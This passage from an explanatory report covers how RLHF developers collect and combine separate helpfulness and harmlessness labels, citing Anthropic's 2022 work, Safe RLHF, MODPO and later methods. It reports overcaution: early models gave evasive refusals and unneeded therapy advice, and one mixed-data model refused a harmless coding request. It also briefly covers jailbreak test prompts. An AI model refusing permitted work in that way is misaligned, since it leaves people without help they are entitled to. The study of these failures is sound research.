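Anthropic used the first approach in 2022. In the two tasks described earlier, annotators picked the more helpful response when they wanted help and the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. The conversation then continued from the chosen response. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons from the first stage.

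Labeling each objective on a separate set of prompts is simple for annotators because they never have to weigh one objective against the other. But it leaves the developer with almost no prompts that have both kinds of label. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) found that the main helpfulness and harmlessness sets share less than 1% of their prompts, so the labels can't be used to identify pairs where the two objectives favor different responses.

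It also ties each objective to a type of request. Anthropic's researchers suspected that a reward model trained on both sets first classifies a prompt by which set it resembles, then scores the response accordingly. That should work for requests that clearly resemble one set, such as help with a bank robbery or a cake recipe. It is less useful for a question about the maximum safe dose of a painkiller, which could come from a worried parent or from someone planning to hurt themselves.

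The helpfulness task wasn't purely about helpfulness, either. Its instructions told annotators to use their overall judgement, not to reward false claims, and to expect a polite refusal of highly inappropriate requests. This is close to an overall preference, collected on prompts where safety rarely mattered. (The 63% agreement rate mentioned earlier for this data is between annotators and Anthropic's own researchers, not between two annotators.)

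### How the harmlessness task encouraged evasive answers

Many of the models trained early in the project responded to anything remotely sensitive with the same exaggerated answers, including advice to seek therapy. The researchers thought that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. A model can score very well on a hostile prompt just by recognising that the request is harmful and replying "I can't answer that", which takes much less skill than being helpful.

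They also blamed the decision to have annotators pick the more harmful response. For a single pair this shouldn't matter much, since the response the annotator didn't pick is the less harmful one. But the conversation continued from the response they picked, so harmlessness conversations tended to get worse with each turn. After the first turn, a model could learn little from the data about handling a harmful request well. The researchers wanted a "hostage negotiator", their term for a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it.

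They partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. For future data, they proposed that annotators in the harmlessness task choose the best response instead of the worst.

That change has its own difficulty. In early versions of the experiment, annotators sometimes found it confusing to pick the least harmful response while trying to provoke harm, and this often led to errors in the data. The researchers give no error rate. Still, annotators struggled with a question about a single objective because the rest of the task had the opposite goal.

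Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) explained it more bluntly in *Constitutional AI*, saying that annotators had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. The two accounts are compatible, because a flat refusal is often the right answer when annotators are asked only which response is less harmful.

The developers replaced the annotators for this objective with an AI model, which compared pairs of responses to harmful prompts using a short list of written principles. People continued to supply the helpfulness labels. The developers could also change the objective more cheaply, by editing the principles instead of collecting new human labels.

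When people later compared the finished models on harmlessness, they were instructed to prefer the less evasive response if both were equally harmless, so the harmlessness scores partly reflected helpfulness. According to Bai and colleagues, this instruction is why the model Anthropic trained only for helpfulness did not score further below the one trained for both.

### Several labels on the same pair

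*BeaverTails* and *PKU-SafeRLHF* collected both labels on every pair, so the developer can see which pairs are, or at least appear to be, conflict pairs.

The qualification matters because mistakes also produce conflicts. Suppose response A is better on both objectives, and annotators get helpfulness right 81% of the time and harmlessness right 79% of the time, as in the earlier estimates from *Safe RLHF*. If the errors are independent, the two labels will favour different responses this often:

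$$0.81 \times 0.21 + 0.19 \times 0.79 \approx 0.32$$

A dataset with no real conflict pairs would therefore appear to have 32%. Using a different annotator for each objective makes independent errors more likely. If one annotator answers both questions, the halo effect will probably link their errors. These linked errors produce fewer false conflicts but also hide some real ones. Using one annotator is cheaper because only one person has to read the responses.

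Showing more objectives at once crowds the screen. In *The urban right to AI* (2026), 18 people compared pairs of images on up to six criteria, using a slider for each. Showing all six at once made participants more tired, so the researchers showed three randomly chosen criteria for each pair.

This halves the work, but any two particular criteria appear together on only a fifth of the screens, so a researcher studying the trade-off between them has to discard 80% of the data. A developer using this method to study conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness would have the same problem, but could avoid it by always showing those two criteria and rotating the rest.

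### Adding an overall question

If annotators also give an overall preference, the developer can check how well the separate labels account for it. *SPEECHCRITIC* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) did this with speech. Listeners heard an English recording and two Japanese versions of it. Most of the Japanese versions were synthetic. Listeners first chose the better version overall, with no ties allowed. They then compared the two on speaker similarity, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio faults, with ties allowed on each.

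Three listeners judged most pairs. To combine their answers, the researchers took the votes for A minus the votes for B on each quality, divided by the number of listeners, and added up the five results:

$$s = \sum_{d=1}^{5} \frac{\text{votes for A}_d - \text{votes for B}_d}{\text{number of listeners}}$$

For example, suppose all three listeners prefer A's speaker similarity (+1), two prefer B's emotion and one rates it a tie (−0.67), one prefers A's pronunciation and two rate it a tie (+0.33), and everything else is tied. The scores add up to +0.67, which favours A.

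This sum predicted the majority's overall choice for 93.0% of 302 pairs. Giving each quality its own weight did no better, at 92.1%. With Spanish versions, where listeners agreed less, the simple sum was right 82.6% of the time.

The result suggests that a developer could drop the overall question and lose little. But the overall question came first, so listeners may have adjusted some of their later answers to match their overall choice, as annotators may have done in MultiPref. Still, 55% of the judgements on separate qualities were ties, so the listeners didn't simply name their overall winner for all five qualities.

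The ties may also make equal weights look better than they are, because weights matter only when qualities conflict. Huo and colleagues don't report accuracy for only the pairs where they do. Equal weights would also be a strange choice for helpfulness and harmlessness, because few people would accept usable bomb-making instructions in exchange for a slightly clearer answer.

### Ratings, then a preference

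In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked annotators for their overall preference last. Annotators first scored each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better response, rated how much better it was on a scale from "slightly" to "much", and gave a reason. They could reject both responses as invalid but couldn't declare a tie, because the researchers wanted to discourage noncommittal answers.

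Wang and colleagues asked the vendor to have three to five people judge each pair. They kept the three most similar answers and averaged them. They dropped pairs where even those three were far apart, and then pairs whose average rounded to zero. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.489 for the raw answers, 0.843 after the first steps and 0.878 at the end. Much of that rise is automatic, since the procedure removes the answers that disagree. Kappa values calculated before this kind of filtering are therefore not directly comparable with values calculated after it.

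The researchers also found a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs whose helpfulness scores were equal. They took this as evidence that preferences capture finer differences than five-point scores do. That may be true, but the procedure alone could produce much of the result. If annotators see no difference between two responses and call one of them "slightly better" at random, three annotators will all agree a quarter of the time, and otherwise the average rounds to zero. With five annotators, at least three will always agree, and only three matching answers count, so every such pair would end up with a "preference".

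A real preference between equally helpful responses could also come from another quality, such as verbosity. The separate scores let the developer check this, which is a good reason to collect both.

### Criteria written for each prompt

The approaches so far use the same objectives for every prompt. In *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), annotators instead wrote criteria for each prompt, then judged pairs of responses by those criteria, with ties allowed. For the wine-stained carpet, a criterion might be whether the response warns about fumes. This is more concrete than "harmlessness", so it leaves less room for different interpretations.

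Writing good criteria is hard, however. Three doctoral students wrote them, and the researchers discarded 23% of the items because the criteria were invalid, then 15% because the students' preferences conflicted. That left 3,725 items for testing reward models, a loss of about a third if the second figure applies to what remained after the first cut. For the 69,000 training pairs with criteria, GPT-4o wrote a criterion that favoured one of two existing responses, and three other models checked the label. This is much cheaper, but the criteria are unrepresentative, because the model wrote each one to have a clear answer for a particular pair.

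Rubrics and checklists, which became popular in 2025 and 2026, go further by scoring responses on criteria specific to each prompt. A rubric for the carpet question might give three points for a method that removes wine, two for a warning about fumes, and minus one for irrelevant advice. An expert or an AI model writes the rubric once for each prompt. An AI judge then typically checks each response against every line, and a program adds up the points.

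Scoring with a rubric is also decomposed judgement, so anything the rubric's writer forgets has no effect on the score. The points for each item fix the trade-offs before anyone has seen a response. But most of the cost is in writing the rubric, so it can be good value when the developer needs to score hundreds of responses to the same prompt, as in reinforcement learning.

Researchers have argued that separate questions are easier for AI judges as well as for human annotators. *UltraFeedback* (2023) used GPT-4 to score about 256,000 responses on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, splitting the assessment into four to reduce ambiguity and difficulty.

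The design of the questionnaire also affects AI judges' answers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested three models on tasks from business research. Their answers on many criteria changed significantly depending on whether the researchers asked about all the criteria together or one at a time, though most of the changes were small or moderate. Which option came first also influenced all three models to some extent.

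It is hard to tell which of these approaches the leading laboratories use now, and published procedures are probably a better guide to the options than to current practice. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says that all the company's harmlessness data came from AI supervision, but this is an older statement about the method from 2022. NVIDIA described its HelpSteer2 procedure in detail, for models it released in 2024.

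### Order, ties and definitions

The best evidence that a questionnaire's layout affects the labels comes from *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023). Kern, Eckman and colleagues randomly assigned 917 annotators to five versions of a task marking offensive language and hate speech. All five groups covered the same 3,000 tweets.

| Version | Marked offensive | Marked as hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
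| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Annotators marked the fewest problems when both questions were on one screen. Kern and colleagues suspect this layout is the most common because it needs the fewest clicks. When annotators went through all the tweets twice, they marked each problem less often if it came second, possibly because they were tired.

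The experiment can't show which version is most accurate. It also used yes-or-no labels on single tweets, and comparisons may be less sensitive to these effects because a change in strictness applies to both responses.

A developer who adds an overall question has to decide whether to ask it before or after the separate ones. Asking it first, as in *SPEECHCRITIC*, can let the overall choice influence the separate answers. If it comes last, as in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators may add up the answers they have already given. Developers can randomise the order and check whether the labels differ, which takes little extra work.

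Whether to allow ties is harder to decide, because people use them differently. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 professional annotators judged pairs from Anthropic's data on helpfulness or harmlessness, with the option to choose "neutral". Among the ten who judged both objectives, how often an annotator chose "neutral" on one was strongly correlated (0.73) with how often they chose it on the other. Ties therefore depend partly on who is judging, so if a different person judges each objective, a difference in tie rates could come from the people rather than the objectives.

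Anthropic's 2022 interface had no button for a tie, but its instructions were to click near the middle of the scale if the responses were equally good. The researchers then left the weakest preferences out of the dataset. This removes most forced guesses, but also some real but slight preferences.

Definitions can reduce double counting as well as misunderstandings. *SPEECHCRITIC* instructed listeners not to penalise emotion, timing or pronunciation again when they judged audio faults. Researchers could similarly tell annotators to ignore bad writing when they judge harmlessness. In 2022, by contrast, Anthropic's researchers mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that varied interpretations would be as valuable as careful checking.

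Some objectives also need different annotators. Anthropic's researchers didn't expect their annotators to check many facts, and noticed that the annotators often preferred responses with broken links. Asking the same people a separate question about accuracy wouldn't have helped much if they still didn't click on the links. With separate questions, a developer can pay doctors to judge only the accuracy of medical answers and have ordinary users judge tone, whereas the doctors would have to judge everything if there were a single overall question.

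### How long the judgements take

| Task | Average time |
|---|---|
| Comparing two chatbot responses on harmlessness | 56 seconds |
| Comparing two chatbot responses on helpfulness | 57 seconds |
| Comparing two summaries overall | 62 seconds |
| Writing feedback on a summary | 183 seconds |

The first two figures come from He and colleagues, who left out pauses of more than 30 seconds. The other two come from *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023). The two studies used different texts, annotators and ways of measuring time, so we can't conclude that separate questions save five seconds.

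Asking annotators for more detail can take far longer than asking them a second question. The annotators in the first study spent about five more minutes per pair watching a replay of their work and explaining each decision aloud.

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), annotators took about six minutes per question to mark three types of error in one response. They took about the same time to give overall preferences for all six possible pairs of four responses. Marking errors in one response therefore took about as long as six comparisons, or about a minute per comparison, similar to the figures in the table. Agreement was higher on each type of error than on the preferences, which the researchers attributed to the more concrete definitions of the error types.

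None of these studies measured how much longer an annotator takes to answer a second question about a pair they have just read, which is the most useful figure for a budget. That depends on how much of the minute they spend on a pair goes to reading. If reading takes 45 seconds and each decision takes 12, one annotator could answer both questions in 69 seconds, while two annotators answering one each would need 114 seconds in total.

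### What a fixed budget buys

With $k$ objectives, each pair needs up to $k$ labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a human label costs $0.67 and an AI label $0.06, not counting the cost of training annotators or setting up the AI judge. At those prices, which are now old, one overall human label on each of 10,000 pairs would cost $6,700. Labeling every pair on two objectives would cost $13,400, and on six objectives $40,200.

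Instead of asking about more objectives, the developer could pay for more opinions on the overall question. If each annotator is right with probability $p$ and their errors are independent, the majority of three is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

With the earlier estimate of 74% for an overall preference, this comes to about 83%.

| Purchase for one pair | Labels | Price at $0.67 each | Annotators' time | Estimated accuracy |
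|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall vote | 1 | $0.67 | 57 seconds | 74% |
| One label on each of two objectives, same annotator | 2 | $1.34 | 69 seconds | 81% and 79% |
| Three overall votes | 3 | $2.01 | 171 seconds | 83% |
| Two objectives, three annotators | 6 | $4.02 | 207 seconds | About 90% on each |

The times assume 45 seconds of reading. They suggest that a price per label overstates the cost of separate questions, because each label's price includes reading time, but an annotator needs to read each pair only once. Three overall votes require three people to read the same pair. In their combined time, one annotator could label two and a half pairs on both objectives.

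The accuracy figures aren't directly comparable because they refer to different questions. Three votes give the developer a more reliable overall winner and some idea of how contested it is, since 3–0 is more convincing than 2–1, but they don't show why anyone voted as they did. Two separate labels show which response is better on each objective, and therefore whether the pair looks like a conflict pair, but not which response should win a conflict. Both labels are less likely to be right than either one alone, at about 64% if the errors are independent.

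The gain from 74% to 83% doesn't always hold. If each pair is either obvious or a coin toss, one overall vote and the majority of three are both right 62% of the time, because combining random guesses doesn't make them more accurate. Extra votes also help little when annotators have opposite priorities. In the earlier worked example, the majority of three would be a coin toss that depended mostly on which annotators were working that day.

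A developer could collect two separate labels per pair first, then buy three overall votes only for pairs where the labels conflict. If the labels conflicted for 20% of pairs, near the top of the range in HUMAINE, the average would be 2.6 labels per pair, compared with 3 for buying overall votes on everything. But if independent errors produced false conflicts in 32% of pairs, the average would be almost 3 even with no real conflicts. The developer would still have the separate labels, which overall votes alone don't provide.

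## Training on labels that are kept separate

Separate labels record which response is more helpful and which is less harmful. Reinforcement learning still requires a single number for each response, so the developer has to combine the objectives at some stage between collecting the labels and finishing the model. The easiest way is to pool all the labels and train one reward model on them.

### What pooling loses

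*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when labels depend on information the reward model isn't given, called hidden context. This can be the objective an annotator was judging, as when a developer merges Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, or the annotator's priorities, as when people who weigh objectives differently give overall preferences.

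They proved that a Bradley–Terry model trained on such data ranks responses by their Borda count, which comes from a voting rule of the same name. A response's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the alternatives:

$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a \succ b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible responses and $p(a \succ b)$ is the share of all labels that favour $a$ over $b$. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair comes up equally often.

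Suppose a user wants to get into a locked car that may not be theirs. One response explains how to do it with a wire, another recommends a locksmith and lists the proof of ownership to bring, and a third just refuses. On helpfulness, annotators rank the instructions first and the refusal last. On harmlessness, they rank the locksmith advice first, then the refusal (equally harmless but more evasive), then the instructions. If 60% of the labels are for helpfulness and nobody makes mistakes, the pooled data look like this:

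| Response | Wins against instructions | Wins against locksmith advice | Wins against refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Locksmith advice | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these figures gives the locksmith advice the highest score. It predicts that annotators will choose the advice over the instructions 58% of the time, but they do so only 40% of the time. Without the refusal in the data, the instructions would come first. The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on a third that hardly anyone wants.

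Each objective's share of the labels also acts as a hidden weight. In this example, the instructions rank first once helpfulness labels make up more than two thirds of the total. A developer who bought extra helpfulness labels because they were easier to get would shift the trade-off toward helpfulness, probably without meaning to.

Pooling also discards how much each choice matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to 20% of users and minus one point to each of the others. The average gain is 1.2 points per user, but users prefer the response without the information in 80% of comparisons, so training makes the chatbot mention it less.

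They also proved that such comparisons don't always contain enough information to recover the average, so no algorithm can fully solve this. Losing that information has the benefit of limiting the influence of people with extreme preferences. If the hidden context only adds the same kind of random noise to every response, the pooled ranking will usually still match the average.

The comparison with voting has limits. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that theories of voting usually assume a fixed list of candidates and full information about each voter's views. Annotators see only a few pairs each, and the reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared. The Borda count is therefore best treated as an approximation of what happens with real data. Dai and Fleisig are also less worried than Siththaranjan and colleagues that annotators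 might misreport their preferences to sway the result, because there are so many possible responses.

An experiment on Anthropic's data gives some idea of the practical downside. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained three reward models and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. Each test pair had a safe response and a harmful one.

| Training labels | Scored the harmful response higher | Matched annotators on helpfulness |
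|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model did worse on each test than the model trained for it. The researchers didn't test a weighted sum of the two separate models, so this doesn't show that combining them would work better. They proposed a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response. Using the low end of that range reduced the 25.1% to 13.4%, with helpfulness accuracy at 66.2%. Their method is useful when nobody recorded which objective each label was for, whereas a developer who kept the labels separate can choose how to combine the objectives.

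### Fixed weights

The standard way to do that is to train one reward model per objective and add up their scores with fixed weights:

$$r_w(x,y) = w\,r_{\text{help}}(x,y) + (1-w)\,r_{\text{harmless}}(x,y)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $w$ is between 0 and 1. Suppose the instructions for opening the car score 3 on helpfulness and −2 on harmlessness, and the locksmith advice scores 1 on both. With $w = 0.5$, the advice wins by 1 to 0.5. With $w = 0.8$, the instructions win by 2 to 1. The order changes at $w = 0.6$.

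With separate labels, a developer can change how the objectives are weighted without collecting new labels or training new reward models. With overall preferences, the developer would have to write new instructions and pay annotators to judge the pairs again. This is the clearest advantage of separate labels, and it holds even if annotators find them no easier to give.

The developer does have to train the language model again. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, write the usual training goal as

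$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r_w(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y|x)}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training. The second term penalises it for moving far from the model it started as, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Repeating the training with different weights produces a set of models with different trade-offs. The best attainable trade-offs, where no objective can improve unless another gets worse, make up the *Pareto front*.

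Tracing the front this way takes a lot of compute. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, *Which Preferences to Train On?* used 102 hours of GPU time to cover eleven weightings, or about nine hours for each.

### How Safe RLHF sets the weight during training

For Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues replaced the fixed weight with a limit on harm. The developer specifies how much harm is acceptable on average, and training adjusts the weight until the model stays within the limit. It works as follows:

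1. The developer trains a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons in the usual way.
2. The developer trains a second model, the cost model, on the harmlessness comparisons. It gives more harmful responses higher scores.
3. The cost model also learns from the safety labels that annotators gave individual responses, so that unsafe responses score above zero and safe ones below.
4. During reinforcement learning, the language model earns reward for helpfulness and pays a penalty for cost.
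5. If the average cost is over the limit, the penalty grows. If it is under the limit, the penalty shrinks.

The safety labels matter because comparisons alone can't define a limit. A Bradley–Terry model learns only the differences between scores, so a cost of zero would mean nothing. Dai and colleagues fixed the zero point by adding two terms to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\log\sigma(C_{\text{worse}} - C_{\text{better}}) - \log\sigma(s_{\text{worse}}\,C_{\text{worse}}) - \log\sigma(s_{\text{better}}\,C_{\text{better}})$$

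$C$ is a response's cost, "worse" means more harmful, and $s$ is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. If the model gives an unsafe response a cost of 2, the safety label adds 0.13 to the loss, compared with 1.31 if the model gives it a cost of −1.

The training problem is then to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost within the limit:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C = \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

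where $\theta$ stands for the language model's parameters and $d$ sets the limit. The researchers used $d = 0$ in the first round and $d = 3$ afterwards, which required an average cost of −3 or lower. Ideally every single response would have to be safe, but reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that. An average is a weaker guarantee. Nine responses with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 8 average −1, which satisfies a limit of zero even though one response is very harmful.

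The size of the penalty is a number $\lambda$, known as a Lagrange multiplier. Leaving aside the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the language model trains on

$$\frac{R - \lambda C}{1+\lambda}$$

so $\lambda = 1$ gives helpfulness and cost equal weight, and $\lambda = 3$ gives cost three quarters of the total. After each step, training updates the multiplier by the rule

$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,J_C$$

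The first round started with $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$. If the average cost were 5 over the limit, $\lambda$ would rise to about 1.05, and if it were 5 under, $\lambda$ would fall to about 0.95.

### What Safe RLHF achieved

Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed penalties: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest and three highest improved one objective but worsened the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 did better, but Safe RLHF still improved the model more, according to GPT-4's comparisons of the responses.

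The result is not decisive, because the researchers tried no fixed penalties between 2 and 5 and may have missed one that worked as well. In principle, if $\lambda$ settles at some value by the end of training, a run with that value fixed from the start should have the same best solution. The main benefit of an adjustable multiplier would then be finding the value without trial and error.

They also trained a model on overall preferences for the same first-round responses that annotators had judged in the agreement experiment. It became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than with Safe RLHF. This is evidence that keeping the labels separate produces a better model. However, the Safe RLHF run also used safety labels and a limit on cost, either of which could have contributed. The safety labels weren't enough by themselves, since training with a plain safety classifier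 instead of the cost model improved harmlessness much less.

Three rounds of data collection and training cut Alpaca-7B's share of harmful responses from 53.08% to 2.45%. The final model was also more helpful. Human judges compared its responses with the original's, and its Elo ratings (the system used to rank chess players) were 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. Those leads imply that it would win about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

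These results are from 2023 and come from a 7-billion-parameter model with a lot of room for improvement. From the second round on, the researchers also added new prompts that had provoked harmful answers. They didn't run three rounds with overall preferences for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the fall in harmful responses came from separating the labels.

### Training directly on the comparisons

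Reinforcement learning is costly and can be unstable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids it by training the language model on the comparisons themselves. It has no separate reward model. A response's score is instead how much more likely the language model has become to write it than it was at the start:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y|x)}$$

Training raises this score for the responses annotators chose and lowers it for those they rejected.

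Zhou and colleagues extended DPO to several objectives in a method called MODPO. With two objectives, the developer first trains an ordinary reward model for harmlessness, then trains the language model on the helpfulness comparisons with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta - (1-w)(h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}})}{w}\right)$$

$\Delta$ is the chosen response's DPO score minus the rejected one's, $h$ is a response's harmlessness score, and $w$ is the weight on helpfulness.

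Suppose the chosen response is better by 1 on helpfulness and worse by 3 on harmlessness. With $w = 0.5$, the best value of $\Delta$ is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so training makes the more helpful response less likely relative to the other one, even though annotators chose it. With $w = 0.8$, the same labels give a best value of +0.2, and training slightly favours the more helpful response.

In theory, MODPO has the same best solution as reinforcement learning with fixed weights. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on safety and on long answers to factual questions, it matched or beat existing methods and used about a third as much computation as reinforcement learning. Only one objective needs comparisons, so the others can use ratings or another kind of score. Each weighting still needs its own training run.

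A simpler option is to merge the separate labels with a rule before training. Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, show why the rule matters. When they used DPO on a plain mixture of helpfulness and safety data, the resulting model refused a harmless request for code but still produced harmful content. Their own method starts with the helpfulness comparison and uses a safety label for each response to decide which one training should favour, and how strongly. With one choice of constants, the targets are:

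| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Target (positive favours the more helpful response) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | +1 |
| Safe | Safe | +0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1 |

When both responses are unsafe, the less helpful one ranks higher, because clear instructions for a crime are worse than muddled ones. The researchers report a 15% improvement in harmlessness from a public dataset, with no loss of helpfulness.

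But the rule is crude, because a yes-or-no safety label doesn't distinguish small risks from large ones. If an annotator labels the strong carpet solvent from the earlier example unsafe, that response ranks below the one suggesting cold water and a cloth, however well the solvent cleans. With a weighted sum of scores, better cleaning could outweigh a small risk.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

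One fixed weight may not suit every prompt. Safety should matter a lot when someone asks about explosives and very little when someone asks for help with algebra. Wang, Xiong and colleagues built ArmoRM, a reward model that learns different weights for different prompts (*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, 2024).

ArmoRM first predicts ratings on 19 objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second, small network then takes the prompt as input and produces a weight for each objective. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, and the final score is the weighted sum of the ratings.

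On RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better of two responses, ArmoRM scored 89.0. A Bradley–Terry model of the same size, which had supplied most of ArmoRM's network, scored 83.6. ArmoRM's largest gains were on difficult chat questions (76.8 against 65.1) and reasoning (97.3 against 86.4). On ordinary chat it did slightly worse, at 96.9 against 99.4.

The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of separate labels, since ArmoRM used additional data. It also learned from ratings, which have their own problems. The network that sets the weights was trained on ten preference datasets with a single choice per pair, so the trade-offs still come from pooled comparisons. But a developer can inspect the weights. If ArmoRM gave safety almost no weight on a question about painkillers, the developer could see that and correct it, which is much harder with a single unexplained score.

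### Results from 2025 and 2026

Developers often add objectives over time and don't want to retrain from scratch. In June 2026, Bhandari and colleagues tested what happens when a model trains on one objective and then another. They used DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with four datasets and the objectives in both orders.

The table shows how well the model retained the first objective. Accuracy here is the share of test pairs on which training shifted the model towards the response with the better label, so 50% means no improvement over the original model.

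| Data | First objective, then second | Accuracy on the first objective after stage one | After stage two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% |
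| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following, then honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instruction-following | 82.4% | 84.1% |

The model lost some of what it had learned about the first objective in five of the eight cases. On both safety datasets, training on harmlessness first gave better final results for both objectives, but by at most 2.4 percentage points and with only one run for each order.

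The cause of the forgetting is unclear. If the objectives conflicted, the updates for the second would partly reverse those for the first. Bhandari and colleagues found instead that the two sets of updates were almost at right angles, and suggest that the model drifted or that some objectives had stronger labels than others. They didn't test training on both objectives at once, so it isn't clear that a developer who can retrain from scratch should train on one objective after the other.

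Other work tries to fit every trade-off into one model. *Which Preferences to Train On?*, from October 2026, introduces MAESTRO, a method that states the weights in the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". The developer can change the trade-off without retraining. When the model was asked which animals to hunt for fun, it listed several if all the weight was on helpfulness. With equal weights, it also gave advice about licences and local laws, and with all the weight on harmlessness, it declined to answer.

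Such a model needs to be trained on many different weightings, and the best selection varies with the objectives. Training mostly on balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humour and helpfulness it left the model with a very narrow range of trade-offs. MAESTRO keeps adjusting the selection towards the weightings on which the model currently performs worst. Its training took 9 GPU hours, compared with 102 for the eleven separate models and 18.5 to 20.4 for the other methods, and it achieved the best trade-offs on most tasks.

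Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* that existing methods miss many of the best attainable trade-offs between objectives, which together form the Pareto front. They tested this on artificial problems where they could calculate the front. Training on one objective ignored the other, and training on a single weighted combination favoured one trade-off. Training only on pairs where the two labels agreed also missed much of the front, because it left out the pairs where they conflicted.

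One of their problems shows how fixed weights can fail. The model picks a number $y$ between 0 and 1, and for a given $x$ the two objectives are

$$r_1 = (x+y)^2, \qquad r_2 = \log\frac{1+x}{1+y}$$

A higher $y$ improves the first objective and harms the second. Both curves bend upwards, so any weighted sum is highest at $y = 0$ or $y = 1$, never at a compromise in between. Setting a minimum for the second objective can give a compromise. If $x = 0$ and $r_2$ has to stay above −0.5, the best choice is $y \approx 0.65$.

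A model that can randomise doesn't need the compromise. With $x = 0$, picking 0 half the time and 1 the other half gives average scores of 0.5 and −0.35, both higher than the 0.25 and −0.41 from always picking 0.5. But few people would want a chatbot that gives dangerous instructions to half the people who ask and refuses the rest, even if its average scores were excellent.

Their method, MOPO, maximises one objective while keeping the others above a minimum, much like Safe RLHF. It learns directly from comparisons, without separate reward or cost models, and adjusts the minimum during training. With a small language model, MOPO scored 0.29 on helpfulness and 0.26 on harmlessness, compared with 0.21 and 0.20 for MODPO. PARM, a newer method that takes the objectives' weights as an input, scored 0.28 and 0.24, so MOPO's lead over it was within the margin of error. When Agnihotri and colleagues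 added humour as a third objective, MOPO scored higher than PARM on helpfulness and humour but lower on harmlessness.

These three papers show that developers can get more out of separate labels than they could in 2023. None of them tests whether the same money spent on overall preferences would have produced a better model.

### Where separate scores go wrong

Weights reflect each objective's relative influence only if the scores have similar scales, and Bradley–Terry scores often don't. Closer agreement between annotators produces larger gaps in scores. So if annotators agree more about harmlessness than about helpfulness, harmlessness will have more influence, even with equal weights. Rewriting the guidelines to make one question easier could therefore change how the finished model trades off the two objectives.

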